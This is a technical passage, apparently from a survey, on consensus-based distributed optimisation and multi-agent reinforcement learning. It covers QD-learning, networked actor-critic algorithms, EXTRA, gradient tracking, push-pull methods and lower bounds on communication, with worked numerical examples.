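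The simulations matched the predicted scaling. Duchi and colleagues gave each of 100 to 900 agents one data point of a classification problem, with 5% of the labels flipped at random, and counted the steps to an accuracy of 0.1. Averaged over 20 runs, the count grew quadratically with n on cycles and linearly on grids, and hardly changed on expanders in which each agent had five neighbours. Dual averaging also needed fewer steps than a method in which a single copy of x passes from agent to agent, especially on expanders. The projected subgradient method was so slow that its results did not fit on the plots. However, it used the step size from its own loose theoretical analysis, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform with a well-chosen one.

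### How often agents should communicate

A count of steps treats a step on a complete graph as no more expensive than a step on a ring. Konstantinos Tsianos, Sean Lawlor and Michael Rabbat (2012), in *Communication/Computation Tradeoffs in Consensus-Based Distributed Optimization*, measured time instead. Let one unit be the time a single processor needs to compute a subgradient on all the data, and let r be the time for one message. With the data split evenly among n processors that each have k neighbours, a step of distributed dual averaging takes

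1/n + kr.

On a complete graph, k is n − 1, so extra processors eventually add more communication time than they save in computation. The best number of processors is about 1/√r. If r is 0.0001, that is 100 processors, and a step takes 0.020 time units, compared with 0.042 for 400 processors. On an expander where each processor has four neighbours, a step with 400 processors takes only 0.0029 units, and the number of steps grows little with n. Adding processors can therefore still reduce the total time on an expander when it no longer does on a complete graph.

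Processors can also skip messages. If r is 0.01, the 400 processors on the expander spend 94% of their time communicating. Communicating only at every tenth step would cut the average time per step from 0.0425 to 0.0065, but disagreement would build up for ten steps at a time, so they would need more steps in total. Whether this reduces the total time depends on r and the spectral gap.

Tsianos and colleagues found that processors can reach a given accuracy sooner by communicating less and less often as the computation goes on. This works because the step size shrinks, so processors take longer to drift apart late in the run. If the j-th interval between messages lasts about j^0.3 steps, for example, the processors communicate about 1,460 times in 10,000 steps. If the intervals grow too fast relative to the decline in step size, the disagreement between processors no longer tends to zero.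 Experiments on a computer cluster, with a metric-learning problem and a non-smooth convex problem, closely matched the theory.

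## Consensus enters Q-learning and actor-critic methods, 2012 to 2018

### QD-learning

The distributed subgradient method minimises fixed objectives. In *QD-Learning*, Kar, Moura and Poor (2012) applied the same combination of averaging and local learning to an environment whose state changes in ways the agents do not know beforehand.

In their model, a remote controller acts on a shared state, and each of n agents incurs a random cost that depends on the state and the action. In a building, for example, the controller sets the heating and the agents are temperature sensors in different rooms. A sensor's cost could be the squared difference between its reading and the desired temperature. The agents want to find the control policy that minimises the discounted total of their average cost. All of them see the state and the controller's action, but each sees only its own cost. Ordinary Q-learning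 would need all n costs in one place at every step, and sending them may take more energy and bandwidth than the agents have.

Each agent keeps its own Q-table. When the controller takes action a in state s and the state changes to s′, agent i updates a single entry:

Q_i(s, a) ← Q_i(s, a) − η Σ_j (Q_i(s, a) − Q_j(s, a)) + α (c_i + γ min Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a)).

The sum runs over the agent's current neighbours. The minimum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and replaces the usual maximum because the agents minimise costs. The η term is an averaging step with weight η on every link. The α term is an ordinary Q-learning step that uses only the agent's own cost c_i. Kar and colleagues call this combination "consensus + innovations".

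Both step sizes shrink with k, the number of times the pair (s, a) has occurred. The learning step α is proportional to 1/k^p, where 1/2 < p ≤ 1, so its sum is infinite and the sum of its squares is finite. The averaging step η is proportional to 1/k^q, where 0 < q < p. The ratio η/α therefore grows without limit, and averaging eventually dominates learning.

A case with two linked agents, one state and one action shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the agents' costs are always 3 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The average cost is 2, so the correct value is 20, but on their own the agents would learn 30 and 10. If η and α stay equal as they shrink, the agents settle at 20.48 and 19.52. If η is always ten times α, they settle at 20.05 and 19.95. If η and α start out equal, with p = 1 and q = 0.2, the ratio η/α passes 250 after 1,000 visits, and the gap between the agents is then about 0.004 and still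 shrinking.

Disagreement does more harm when there are several actions, because the minimum isn't linear. Suppose one agent estimates the costs of two actions as 10 and 30, and another estimates them as 30 and 10. Each agent assumes that the controller will choose the action with that agent's lower estimate, so each expects a future cost of 10. Their averaged table has 20 for both actions, so the true minimum is 20. The network would therefore underestimate future costs until the agents agreed.

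The gap between p and q must also allow for occasional very large costs. If the costs have a finite moment of order 2 + ε, the largest of k costs can be of order k^(1/(2+ε)), so Kar and colleagues require q < p − 1/(2+ε). For normally distributed costs, any q below p meets this condition. With p = 1, any q of 1/2 or less meets it for every ε > 0.

The network only has to be connected on average, meaning that the links with a positive probability of working form a connected graph. Links may fail at random, and failures at the same moment may be correlated, as when interference disrupts several radio channels at once, but failures at different times must be independent. Gossip on a path of four agents qualifies, although only one link is active at a time and the graph is therefore never connected. Such a network is not B-connected for any B, because random failures eventually leave a gap longer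 than B, however large B is.

Kar and colleagues prove that, with probability one, every agent's table converges to the one that centralised Q-learning would find from the average cost. The controller may choose actions in any way, including on the basis of what the agents have learned, as long as every state-action pair keeps recurring. The proof first shows that the tables stay bounded and that the agents come to agree. The averaging terms cancel when summed over the network, so only the learning terms change the mean table. Once the agents nearly agree, the learning terms amount to a centralised Q-learning update with a vanishing error.

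The theorem gives no convergence rate, and learning can be very slow with the step sizes it allows. In the example with one state, even a central learner with α = 1/k needs about a thousand times as many visits to halve its error. From 2019 onwards, researchers derived finite-time rates for consensus-based TD learning.

In the simulation, 40 agents on a ring exchanged Q-table entries with their nearest neighbours over links that failed half the time. The problem had two states, two actions, mean costs between 0 and 400, and a discount factor γ of 0.7. A randomly chosen agent's four entries converged almost as fast as those of central Q-learning on one random sequence of states and actions. Kar and colleagues expected the same on larger problems, but a single run with four table entries is little evidence for that.

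### Agents that choose their own actions

A table of Q-values becomes unmanageable when the agents choose their own actions, since 20 states and 20 agents with two actions each would require about 21 million entries. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues replaced both the remote controller and the table. In their networked multi-agent MDP, every agent sees the state and the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) but only its own rewards, and the communication network may change at every step.

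The agents choose their actions independently once they know the state. The joint policy is therefore a product,

π(a | s) = π_1(a_1 | s) × … × π_n(a_n | s),

and agent i controls only the parameters θ_i of its own factor. Together the agents maximise J, the long-run average per step of their mean reward.

The product form lets each agent compute its own part of the gradient. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and only one term in the sum depends on θ_i, so the policy gradient theorem becomes

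∇_i J = expected value of Q(s, a) ∇ log π_i(a_i | s),

where Q is the team's Q-function for the mean reward. Agent i does not need to know the other agents' policies, only what they did.

The agent can also subtract from Q anything that does not depend on its own action. The probabilities of its actions always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero and the subtracted part has no effect on average. Zhang and colleagues use this to define a local advantage,

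A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | s) Q(s, b, a_−i),

where a_−i stands for the other agents' actions and the sum runs over everything agent i could have done instead. Suppose that, given what the others did, the team's value is 30 if agent i turns left and 20 if it turns right, and that it does each half the time. The advantage of turning left is 5 and that of turning right is −5. The agent learns from the difference its own choice made, not from the overall level of 20 or 30, to which everyone contributed.

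### Sharing the action-value parameters

In the first of their two algorithms, each agent i approximates the team's Q-function by a parameter vector ω_i times shared features φ(s, a). After the joint action a in state s, one round goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the new state s′ and its own reward r_i, and updates its running average reward: μ_i ← (1 − α) μ_i + α r_i.
2. It draws its next action from its own policy, carries it out, and observes the new joint action a′.
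3. It computes its TD error, δ_i = r_i − μ_i + Q(s′, a′; ω_i) − Q(s, a; ω_i), with the μ_i from before step 1.
4. It updates its critic to ω̃_i = ω_i + α δ_i φ(s, a).
5. It computes the local advantage A_i from ω_i and updates its actor: θ_i ← θ_i + β A_i ∇ log π_i(a_i | s).
6. It sends ω̃_i to its neighbours and averages: ω_i ← Σ_j w_ij ω̃_j.

The agents never share μ_i, so each μ_i settles at that agent's own average reward instead of the team's. This does no harm, because the critic works as long as the mean of the n TD errors is correct. That mean contains the mean reward minus the mean of the μ_i, as a central learner's error would.

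The critic update has no minimum or maximum over actions, so it avoids the bias that disagreement causes in QD-learning. If W is doubly stochastic, the mean of the critics follows the central TD update exactly, even while the agents disagree. The critics must still agree eventually, because each actor uses its own agent's critic.

### Sharing the state values and a reward model

The first algorithm needs the next joint action before it can update. The second uses the state-value function V(s; v_i) instead, so it needs only s, a and s′. If the TD error for V is computed from the team's reward, it equals the advantage of the joint action on average, and the actor could use it directly. But agent i observes only its own reward. If one joint action gives the four agents rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 and another gives each of them 3, agent 1's private TD error would favour the first, even though the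 second gives the team more in total.

Zhang and colleagues therefore have every agent also learn a model R̄(s, a; λ_i) of the mean reward. One round has these steps:

1. The agent observes s′ and r_i, and updates its average reward μ_i as before.
2. It moves the reward model's prediction towards its own reward: λ̃_i = λ_i + α (r_i − R̄(s, a; λ_i)) f(s, a), where f(s, a) are the model's features.
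3. It computes δ_i = r_i − μ_i + V(s′; v_i) − V(s; v_i) from its own reward and uses it to update the critic v_i.
4. It computes a second TD error with R̄(s, a; λ_i) in place of r_i, and uses this one to update its actor.
5. It sends the new average reward, reward model and critic to its neighbours, and averages all three with theirs.

In the example, the model would learn mean rewards of 2 and 3, and agent 1's actor would correctly favour the second joint action. The agents must now average μ_i as well, because each actor uses its own copy in step 4 and the errors no longer cancel. Learning the reward model is true distributed optimisation. Each agent fits the model to its own rewards by least squares, and the model that minimises the total squared error across all agents is also the best fit to the mean reward.

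Zhang and colleagues argue that rewards stay private because agents send only parameters, and nobody can recover another agent's reward function from a model of the mean. But the messages can still reveal individual rewards. Suppose an agent at the end of a fixed path has only one neighbour, and the two use Metropolis weights. The neighbour knows both numbers that go into the end agent's average, so it can work out the end agent's μ after averaging. If this μ is 2, the step size is 0.1 and the end agent's next message contains 2.3, then 2.3 = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 r, so the reward r was 5.

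### Time scales and random weights

The ratio of the actor's step size β to the critic's step size α must tend to zero, so that the policy is almost fixed while the critic learns. In their simulations with linear features, Zhang and colleagues used α = 1/t^0.65 and β = 1/t^0.85, for which the ratio shrinks slowly. The actor's step is a quarter of the critic's after 1,000 rounds and still 6% after a million.

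Averaging is faster than both because its weights do not shrink, while every new disturbance is proportional to α. Disagreement between the critics therefore shrinks in proportion to α, by the same reasoning as in the distributed subgradient method. QD-learning gets the same result with a shrinking averaging step, provided it shrinks slowly enough.

The weight matrix W(t) may be random, subject to four conditions:

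- Every row sums to one, every column sums to one on average, and no positive weight falls below a fixed minimum.
- Agents that are not linked at time t give each other no weight.
- Averaging reduces the expected squared disagreement by at least a fixed factor.
- Given the past, the weights are independent of the rewards.

For gossip, the third condition holds exactly when the underlying network is connected. The first condition is weaker than what average consensus requires, since columns only have to sum to one on average. This allows broadcast gossip, in which one agent sends its value and its listeners move towards it without replying. If two agents hold 0 and 4 and the first broadcasts, the second moves halfway, to 2, and their mean falls from 2 to 1. If the second broadcasts instead, the mean rises to 3. Such errors would remain in the final value under plain averaging, but in the learning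 algorithm they shrink along with the disagreement that causes them, and new TD updates keep correcting the critics.

### What the theorems guarantee

The convergence proofs cover linear function approximation only. For a fixed policy, all critics converge with probability one to the parameters a central TD learner would find if it saw every agent's rewards. The proof splits the critics into their mean and their disagreement, as the proof for the subgradient method does. It shows that the disagreement vanishes and that the mean follows the differential equation for central TD learning.

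The theorems assume that no combination of the critic's features gives the same value for every state and action. With an average-reward objective, adding a constant to every Q-value leaves all TD errors unchanged, so the critic would otherwise have no unique limit. The theorems also assume bounded rewards and policies that give every action a positive probability.

The guarantee for the actors is weaker. The policy parameters converge to a point where the estimated gradient is zero, or to the edge of the bounded region that the proof confines them to. The estimated gradient is biased if the features cannot represent the team's values exactly, so the agents end up near a local optimum if the approximation is good. Zhang and colleagues note that even a single agent can't be guaranteed a better result with general linear features. Neural networks have no guarantee, since TD learning with nonlinear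 approximation can diverge even with a single agent.

### The simulations

Zhang and colleagues first tested both algorithms on a random decision process with 20 agents, 20 states and two actions per agent. Mean rewards differed between agents and ranged from 0 to 4. The first algorithm's critic had 10 parameters, while a full table would have needed 21 million entries. At every step the agents communicated over a new random graph with a fifth of all possible links, or about 38. Zhang and colleagues compared the algorithms with two central actor-critic learners that had access to every reward.

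Both algorithms reached about the same long-run reward as their centralised counterparts and learned similar policies. The critics reached consensus long before the policies settled, although their values converged more slowly than those of the centralised critics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convergence was slower because information takes time to spread.

The second test used neural networks in a navigation task adapted from work by Ryan Lowe and colleagues. Ten agents moved around a square, each trying to reach its own landmark. An agent's reward was minus its distance to the landmark, with a further penalty of 1 for a collision, and a random factor between 0 and 2 scaled the rewards to represent different priorities. The actor and the critic each had one hidden layer of 24 units, with constant step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01 respectively. Over ten runs of 200 episodes, both algorithms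 came close to the returns of their centralised versions but learned slightly more slowly. The algorithm with state values and a reward model tended to earn more, with less variation between runs.

These experiments compare averaging with central learning but not with agents that learn alone, so they can't show how much of the performance came from communication. Researchers took up that question from 2021 onwards. The changing random graphs also favoured averaging, because a new graph at every step spreads information quickly even if each graph is sparse. The results are therefore weak evidence of how averaging performs on a fixed path or on two groups joined by a single link.

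### Averaging policies instead of critics

Actor-critic learners had averaged parameters before 2018. In 2010, Paris Pennesi and Ioannis Paschalidis published a distributed actor-critic algorithm for mobile sensor networks in which identical agents learn the same task independently and share their policy parameters with their neighbours. Since the agents do not affect one another's tasks, each can try out its own policy, and averaging pools their experience.

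*Distributed off-Policy Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Policy Consensus* (Zhang and Zavlanos, 2019) extended policy averaging to agents whose different tasks affect one another. Each agent has a private critic that estimates only that agent's future rewards. Each agent also keeps a copy of the whole team's policy, takes a step that would increase its own rewards, and averages the result with its neighbours' copies. This is close to the distributed subgradient method, with each agent's private return as its objective.

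Because the agents share one environment, evaluating each agent's copy of the policy would require all agents to follow agent 1's copy for a while, then agent 2's, and so on. Zhang and Zavlanos avoid this with off-policy learning, in which all agents follow one fixed behaviour policy and use the resulting data to evaluate other policies. The critics use gradient TD learning, a variant of TD learning that remains stable with such data. However, this approach changes the objective, which now weights each state by how often the behaviour policy visits it, and the gradient is only approximate.

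They prove that all copies converge to a set of points where this approximate gradient, summed over the agents, is zero. The theorem requires policies that are linear in their features, critics with matching features, and parameters that stay bounded. It also requires the critics to converge between actor updates, which in the simulation happened once every 20 critic updates.

In that simulation, six dispatch centres on a two-by-three grid sent vehicles to one another to meet fluctuating demand and were penalised for shortages. Over five runs, the agents' copies of the policy came to agree. Those of agents 1 and 3 improved, but agent 2's became worse, so it must have started with a better policy than the one they agreed on. Zhang and Zavlanos explain that the problem is nonlinear and the algorithm guarantees only a local optimum. In such problems, averaging two good policies can produce a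 bad one. For example, if one linear policy steers a vehicle a metre to the left of an obstacle and another steers it a metre to the right, their average steers it into the obstacle.

The schemes also differ in how much data their agents send. The first test by Zhang and colleagues had 20 agents, 20 states and five policy parameters per agent. The messages for a test of that size would be as follows.

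| Scheme | Neighbours exchange | Numbers per message | The agent does not send |
|---|---|---|---|
| QD-learning | The current table entry | 1 | Costs |
| Actor-critic with Q-parameters | Critic | 10 | Rewards, policy |
| Actor-critic with a reward model | Critic, reward model, average reward | 16 | Rewards, policy |
| Policy averaging | The whole team's policy | 100 | Rewards, critic |

Messages in policy averaging grow with the number of agents, because every agent has to learn everyone's policy. QD-learning uses the smallest messages but the most memory.

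### Policy evaluation as an optimisation problem

With linear features, it is easy to see why TD learning is not gradient descent. If there is a discount factor, the expected TD update is b − Aω, where

A = expected value of φ(s) (φ(s) − γ φ(s′))ᵀ and b = expected value of r φ(s).

Learning stops where Aω = b. But the linear update is generally not the gradient of any function, because A would have to be symmetric and generally is not.

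Wai, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Double Averaging Primal-Dual Optimization*, found the same point by minimising a different quantity, the mean squared projected Bellman error. This measures how far Aω is from b. With a single feature it is

(Aω − b)² / (2C),

where C is the expected value of φ(s)². All agents see the states, so all of them can compute A and C from a recorded sequence of steps. Only b depends on the rewards, and agent i knows just its own part b_i. If every agent uses b_i in place of b, the average of their objectives has the same minimiser as the original. For A = C = 1 and b_i equal to 8, 0, 0 and 0, the task is once again to find the average, 2.

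The square makes it hard to process the data one step at a time. The numbers 0 and 4 have an average of 2, whose square is 4, but the average of their squares is 8. Wai and colleagues remove the square by adding a second variable:

(Aω − b_i)² / (2C) = max over y of [ y (Aω − b_i) − C y² / 2 ].

The maximum is at y = (Aω − b_i)/C, and substituting it gives the left-hand side. On the right, A, b_i and C no longer multiply one another, so each recorded step contributes a separate term. The agents now minimise over a common ω while each maximises over a private y_i. This is a saddle-point problem, called primal-dual because ω is the primal variable and the y_i are the dual variables.

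Here the agents average gradients. Each agent keeps an estimate of the gradient over all agents and all recorded steps, and corrects it using its neighbours' estimates and the gradient from a newly processed step. Wai and colleagues call this double averaging, over space and over time. They prove that the method converges geometrically, so each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about the same number of steps. The other methods cannot converge this fast because their step sizes shrink.

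However, the result covers a narrower task, in which the policy is fixed and the agents work through a finite batch of recorded steps. The estimates converge at a geometric rate to the best fit for that batch. Further optimisation cannot reduce the error of the best fit itself, which typically shrinks only with the square root of the number of recorded steps.

### If every agent sees everything but the rewards

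All these methods except the 2010 one, whose agents have separate tasks, assume that every agent observes the full state and the joint action. According to Kar and colleagues, agents in some applications can see the actions directly, as when market participants know a regulator's decisions. Otherwise the controller can broadcast the actions, since it has enough energy and an action from a finite set takes only a few bits. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could be a limitation in some applications, and they leave partial observation of the state for future work.

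Neither reason carries over easily to agents that choose their own actions. No controller broadcasts the joint action, so at every step each of 20 agents must find out what the other 19 have just done. Zhang and colleagues assume this knowledge in the definition of their model without arguing for it. They also change the navigation task so that every agent can see all positions. Zhang and Zavlanos defend the assumption only by saying that it is common in reinforcement learning.

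The assumption that every agent knows the state and all actions also weakens the case for averaging critics, because each agent then lacks only the mean reward, which is one number per step. With that number, each agent could run the central critic by itself, and all the copies would be identical. In the test with 20 agents, sharing critics over 38 links means sending 760 numbers per step. On a fixed network, the agents could instead add up their rewards along a tree and send the mean back, which would take 38 numbers and add a short delay.

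Averaging critics is still useful if links change too often to maintain a tree, or if agents refuse to disclose their rewards. The second reason is weakened by the fact that a neighbour can sometimes reconstruct the rewards from the messages. It also assumes that agents use their hidden rewards honestly. An agent that doubles its rewards before learning from them gets twice the weight in the team's objective, and the other agents cannot check whether it has done so.

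If agents observe only their own surroundings, they evaluate different features at the same moment. The mean of their TD errors then no longer matches the TD error of any central learner, and the convergence proofs do not apply.

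## Exact convergence and the limits on speed, 2013 to 2018

While consensus averaging was spreading into reinforcement learning, optimisation researchers were still trying to overcome a weakness of the distributed subgradient method. The agents stay some distance from the optimum if the step size is constant, and reach it only slowly if the step size shrinks. Nedić, Olshevsky and Shi (2016), in *Achieving Geometric Convergence for Distributed Optimization over Time-Varying Graphs*, call this an "exactness-speed dilemma". Two methods, EXTRA and gradient tracking, resolved it for smooth objectives.

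### EXTRA

As the two-agent example showed, the agents' own slopes push them away from the common optimum. Shi, Ling and colleagues (2014) conclude in *EXTRA* that agents with a constant step size can agree on a point and stay there only if it minimises every f_i. Averaging gradients with direct neighbours does not help, because the average over a neighbourhood generally differs from the average over the network, as Nedić and colleagues note in their survey.

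Write g(k) for the list of the agents' own gradients, each taken at that agent's current value. EXTRA begins with an ordinary step, x(1) = W x(0) − α g(0), and then repeats

x(k+2) = (I + W) x(k+1) − ½ (I + W) x(k) − α (g(k+1) − g(k)),

where I is the identity matrix. Shi and colleagues obtained this rule by writing down the ordinary method for two successive steps, with W in the later one and ½ (I + W) in the earlier one, and subtracting. Adding up all the steps so far gives a form that is easier to interpret:

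x(k+1) = W x(k) − α g(k) − ½ (d(0) + … + d(k−1)), with d(t) = x(t) − W x(t).

The first two terms are the ordinary method. The last is a correction based on d(t), the difference between each agent's value and its neighbourhood average at step t. An agent that keeps ending up above its neighbours builds up a downward correction. Once the values stop changing, the correction must have stopped changing too, so d is zero and the agents agree. The correction then cancels each agent's own gradient step. Because W preserves the sum, the entries of d always add up to zero, and so do the corrections. The gradients must therefore add up to zero as well, which means the agents have reached the optimum of f.

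In the example with two agents, whose objectives are (3/2)(x − 1)² and (1/2)(x + 1)², the corrections settle at −0.15 and 0.15. These cancel the agents' gradient steps at x = 0.5, where the slopes are −1.5 and 1.5 and the step size is 0.1. Both agents are within 0.001 of 0.5 after 27 steps. A central machine with the same step size takes 28, and the distributed subgradient method with shrinking steps takes about 6,000.

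If W has no negative eigenvalues, as with lazy Metropolis weights, any step size below 1/L guarantees convergence, where L is the fastest rate at which any agent's gradient can change. This limit does not depend on the size or shape of the network. The choice of W still affects the speed, and Shi and colleagues observe that the weights that make plain averaging fastest do not appear to be the best here.

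EXTRA's convergence proof assumes convex objectives. *Convergence Analysis of EXTRA in Non-convex Distributed Optimization* (2025) shows that on smooth non-convex objectives the agents still agree on a point where the average gradient is zero. They also avoid strict saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the objective curves downward in some direction.

### Gradient tracking

Another remedy is to have each agent follow an estimate of the average gradient instead of its own gradient. The average keeps changing as the agents move, but Minghui Zhu and Sonia Martínez had already studied how a network can follow the average of changing quantities. In 2015 Jinming Xu and colleagues used the idea for convex optimisation, and Paolo Di Lorenzo and Gesualdo Scutari developed it independently for non-convex problems. Qu and Li proposed a similar scheme in *Harnessing Smoothness to Accelerate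 Distributed Optimization* (2016), at the same time as Nedić, Olshevsky and Shi, whose version is called DIGing.

In DIGing each agent keeps a tracker y_i alongside its value x_i. The tracker starts at the agent's own gradient, y(0) = g(0), and the agents repeat

x(k+1) = W x(k) − α y(k),

y(k+1) = W y(k) + g(k+1) − g(k).

The second line averages the trackers and then adds the change in each agent's own gradient. If W is doubly stochastic, averaging leaves the mean of the trackers unchanged. Writing ȳ and ḡ for the means over all agents,

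ȳ(k+1) − ḡ(k+1) = ȳ(k) − ḡ(k) = … = ȳ(0) − ḡ(0) = 0.

The mean of the trackers therefore equals the average gradient at every step, even while the individual trackers are far from it.

This identity means the agents can stop only at a point where they agree and the average gradient is zero. When the values stop changing, the second line reduces to y = W y, so on a connected network all trackers equal some common number c. Averaging the first line over the agents gives x̄ = x̄ − αc, so c is zero. The first line then becomes x = W x, so the agents agree. The average gradient equals c, so it is also zero.

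For the two agents, again with a step size of 0.1 and weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the first steps are as follows.

| Step | Values x | Own slopes g | Trackers y | Mean of g and of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | −3, 1 | −3, 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.3, −0.1 | −2.1, 0.9 | −1.1, −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.31, 0.01 | −2.07, 1.01 | −0.82, −0.24 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0.317, 0.109 | −2.049, 1.109 | −0.654, −0.286 | −0.47 |
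| 10 | 0.430, 0.428 | −1.710, 1.428 | −0.125, −0.158 | −0.141 |
| Limit | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Agent 2's own slope is positive throughout and would by itself move the agent down towards −1. After one step its tracker is negative because it includes part of agent 1's slope, and from then on agent 2 moves up. Both agents are within 0.001 of 0.5 after 29 steps.

The identity depends on the starting values, and nothing restores it once it fails. If both trackers started at 0 instead of −3 and 1, the two agents would stay at x = 0 forever, because both trackers would stay at 0. A message that gets through in only one direction can introduce a similar permanent error. Tracking also doubles the size of the messages, because agents send both x_i and y_i, while with EXTRA they send only x_i.

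The two methods are otherwise close relatives. Eliminating y from DIGing gives

x(k+2) = 2W x(k+1) − W² x(k) − α (g(k+1) − g(k)),

which differs from EXTRA only in its mixing matrices. The main advantage of tracking is that its proof also covers changing networks.

### What a geometric rate requires

Both methods converge geometrically when the objectives are smooth and strongly convex. Smoothness means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, which excludes kinks. Strong convexity means that it changes by at least μ times that distance, which excludes flat stretches. In one dimension, the curvature then lies between μ and L. The two agents' objectives have curvatures of 3 and 1, so they satisfy both conditions, while the objectives |x − a_i| satisfy neither.

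For EXTRA, only the average objective has to be strongly convex. Shi and colleagues prove that, without strong convexity, the average squared violation of the optimality conditions over k steps decreases at a rate of 1/k. DIGing needs every f_i to be convex and at least one to be strongly convex. It also needs a B-connected network with doubly stochastic weights.

The DIGing proof bounds four quantities in a cycle, each in terms of the one before it. The agents' distance from the optimum limits how much their gradients change, which limits how far the trackers can disagree. The trackers' disagreement, multiplied by the step size α, limits the disagreement between the agents' values. If the values nearly agree, the method is close to ordinary gradient descent, which limits the distance from the optimum. Each bound has a factor, and if the product of the four factors is less than one, all four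 quantities shrink geometrically. Since α appears in only one factor, a small enough step size always suffices.

Such a proof gives valid but pessimistic guarantees. For the two agents, the theorem allows step sizes up to about 0.005 and guarantees a thousandfold reduction in error in about 2,000 steps. The agents actually converge for any step size up to about 0.46, and with a step size of 0.1 the error eventually falls a thousandfold every 27 steps.

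### One-way links

Doubly stochastic weights are hard to arrange when links are one-way. In *Distributed optimization over time-varying directed graphs*, Nedić and Olshevsky (2013) avoided the need for them by adding a subgradient step to push-sum. In their subgradient-push method, each agent does one push-sum step, takes a subgradient of its own objective at the ratio of its sum s_i to its weight v_i, and subtracts α times that subgradient from s_i. Because the ratio corrects for uneven influence, every objective counts equally.

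With suitable shrinking steps and bounded subgradients, all the ratios converge to the same minimiser on any B-strongly connected network. Each agent must know its current out-degree but doesn't need to know the number of agents or the network's structure. Earlier combinations of push-sum and optimisation had assumed a fixed network. The error after t steps is of order ln t/√t, but the constant factor can be as large as n^(2nB). This constant grows only polynomially with n on networks where every agent always has the same number of incoming and outgoing links.

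*Stochastic Gradient-Push for Strongly Convex Functions on Time-Varying Directed Graphs* (Nedić and Olshevsky, 2014) improved the rate to ln t/t for smooth, strongly convex objectives, even with noisy gradients. It left open whether 1/t was possible on changing one-way networks of unknown size. Without gradient noise, adding push-sum to gradient tracking gives a geometric rate on such networks, and Nedić, Olshevsky and Shi called this version Push-DIGing. An earlier combination of push-sum with EXTRA worked only for step sizes within a certain interval, which was empty for some networks.

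Push-pull dispenses with the ratio. Pu, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Push-Pull Gradient Methods for Distributed Optimization in Networks*, use two matrices:

x(k+1) = R (x(k) − α y(k)),

y(k+1) = C y(k) + g(k+1) − g(k).

R is row-stochastic, so agents that agree continue to agree, and C is column-stochastic, so the tracking identity still holds. Neither matrix has to be doubly stochastic. Each receiver chooses the weights in R for the values it pulls in. Each sender chooses how to split its tracker among its listeners, so it again needs to know its out-degree. Ran Xin and Usman Khan independently published a similar method in the same year.

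With the distributed subgradient method, a row-stochastic matrix makes the agents minimise a sum with the wrong weights. In push-pull, the agents' uneven influence changes only the effective step size, because the trackers still add up to the full sum of the gradients. The trackers no longer become equal but settle into fixed proportions determined by C, and the argument about the resting point then shows that they must all be zero.

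The two matrices can use different links. In a star of four agents, the hub can keep its own value while each leaf moves halfway towards it, and each leaf can send half its tracker to the hub. The hub then collects all the gradients and in effect runs gradient descent, as a central server would. In general, Pu and colleagues require at least one agent that can pass its value to all the others through R and receive all their trackers through C, either directly or through other agents. They prove geometric convergence on fixed networks and for a gossip version.

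### Momentum before exact convergence

A geometric rate can still be slow. A central machine can speed up gradient descent with Yurii Nesterov's momentum, which takes each gradient at a point slightly further along the current direction. For smooth convex objectives, the excess then falls as 1/k², and no method that uses only gradients can improve on this order in the worst case.

In *Fast Distributed Gradient Methods*, Jakovetić, Xavier and Moura (2011) proposed two distributed gradient methods that use momentum. The first, D-NG, combines momentum with the usual single averaging step per iteration and a shrinking step size. The gap between its objective value and the optimum falls as log k/k, where k is the number of iterations. They also show that the ordinary distributed gradient method cannot guarantee a rate better than 1/k^(2/3) on the same class of problems.

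Their second method, D-NC, keeps the step size constant and averages many times between gradient steps, so that the agents stay close enough together to imitate the central method. After k gradient steps, it matches the central rate of 1/k². However, the agents need more averaging as their accuracy improves, and the number of message rounds per gradient step grows as log k. On the path of four agents with lazy Metropolis weights, gradient step 100 takes 125 rounds. Because this growth is slow, the rate after K total rounds is only slightly worse than 1/K².

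Unlike the central method, both methods require bounded gradients. Jakovetić and colleagues prove that without this assumption, their methods and the ordinary distributed gradient method can become arbitrarily slow.

### The lower bound

These results did not show how much of the delay came from the algorithms and how much from the network. Scaman, Bach and colleagues (2017) answered this in *Optimal algorithms for smooth and strongly convex distributed optimization in networks* by counting computation and communication separately. Computing one gradient takes one unit of time, and one round of messages takes τ. Their condition number κ is the largest curvature of any agent's objective divided by the smallest. Their measure of the network, γ, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a weighted graph Laplacian divided by the largest. On a long path with lazy Metropolis weights, γ nearly equals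 the spectral gap.

They prove that for every γ there are a network and a set of objectives on which reaching accuracy ε takes at least the order of

√κ ln(1/ε) gradient steps and √(κ/γ) ln(1/ε) rounds of communication.

The total time is therefore at least of order √κ (1 + τ/√γ) ln(1/ε). The bound applies to any method in which agents start from zero, compute gradients of their own objectives, and form linear combinations of what they have computed or received.

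The proof uses a function that Nesterov designed to be hard for a single machine. Its coordinates form a chain, and a gradient can make a coordinate non-zero only after the previous one has become non-zero. Every coordinate that is still zero adds to the error. Scaman and colleagues give alternate links of the chain to agents at opposite ends of a path. After an agent at one end makes a coordinate non-zero, only agents at the other end can do the same for the next, so information has to cross the path each time. Each crossing takes a number of rounds proportional to n, which is on the order of 1/√γ because 1/√γ is about 2n/π for a path.

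### Several rounds for each gradient

Scaman and colleagues match the bound with an algorithm called MSDA (multi-step dual accelerated). Each agent holds a target slope and finds the point where its own objective has that slope. The targets always add up to zero, so if all agents find the same point, the slopes there add up to zero and the point is the optimum. Otherwise, an agent lowers its target if its point is above its neighbours' points and raises it if its point is below them. The two agents in the example start with targets of 0, which put them at 1 and −1, and finish with targets of −1.5 and 1.5, which put both at 0.5.

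Nesterov's momentum speeds up the adjustment of the targets. With one round of messages per adjustment, the method needs on the order of √(κ/γ) ln(1/ε) gradient steps, which is 1/√γ times too many. MSDA therefore uses about 1/√γ rounds per adjustment, and these must be accelerated. In Chebyshev acceleration, each agent combines its latest average with its value from the previous round, using weights from a known sequence of polynomials that suppress all patterns of disagreement at once.

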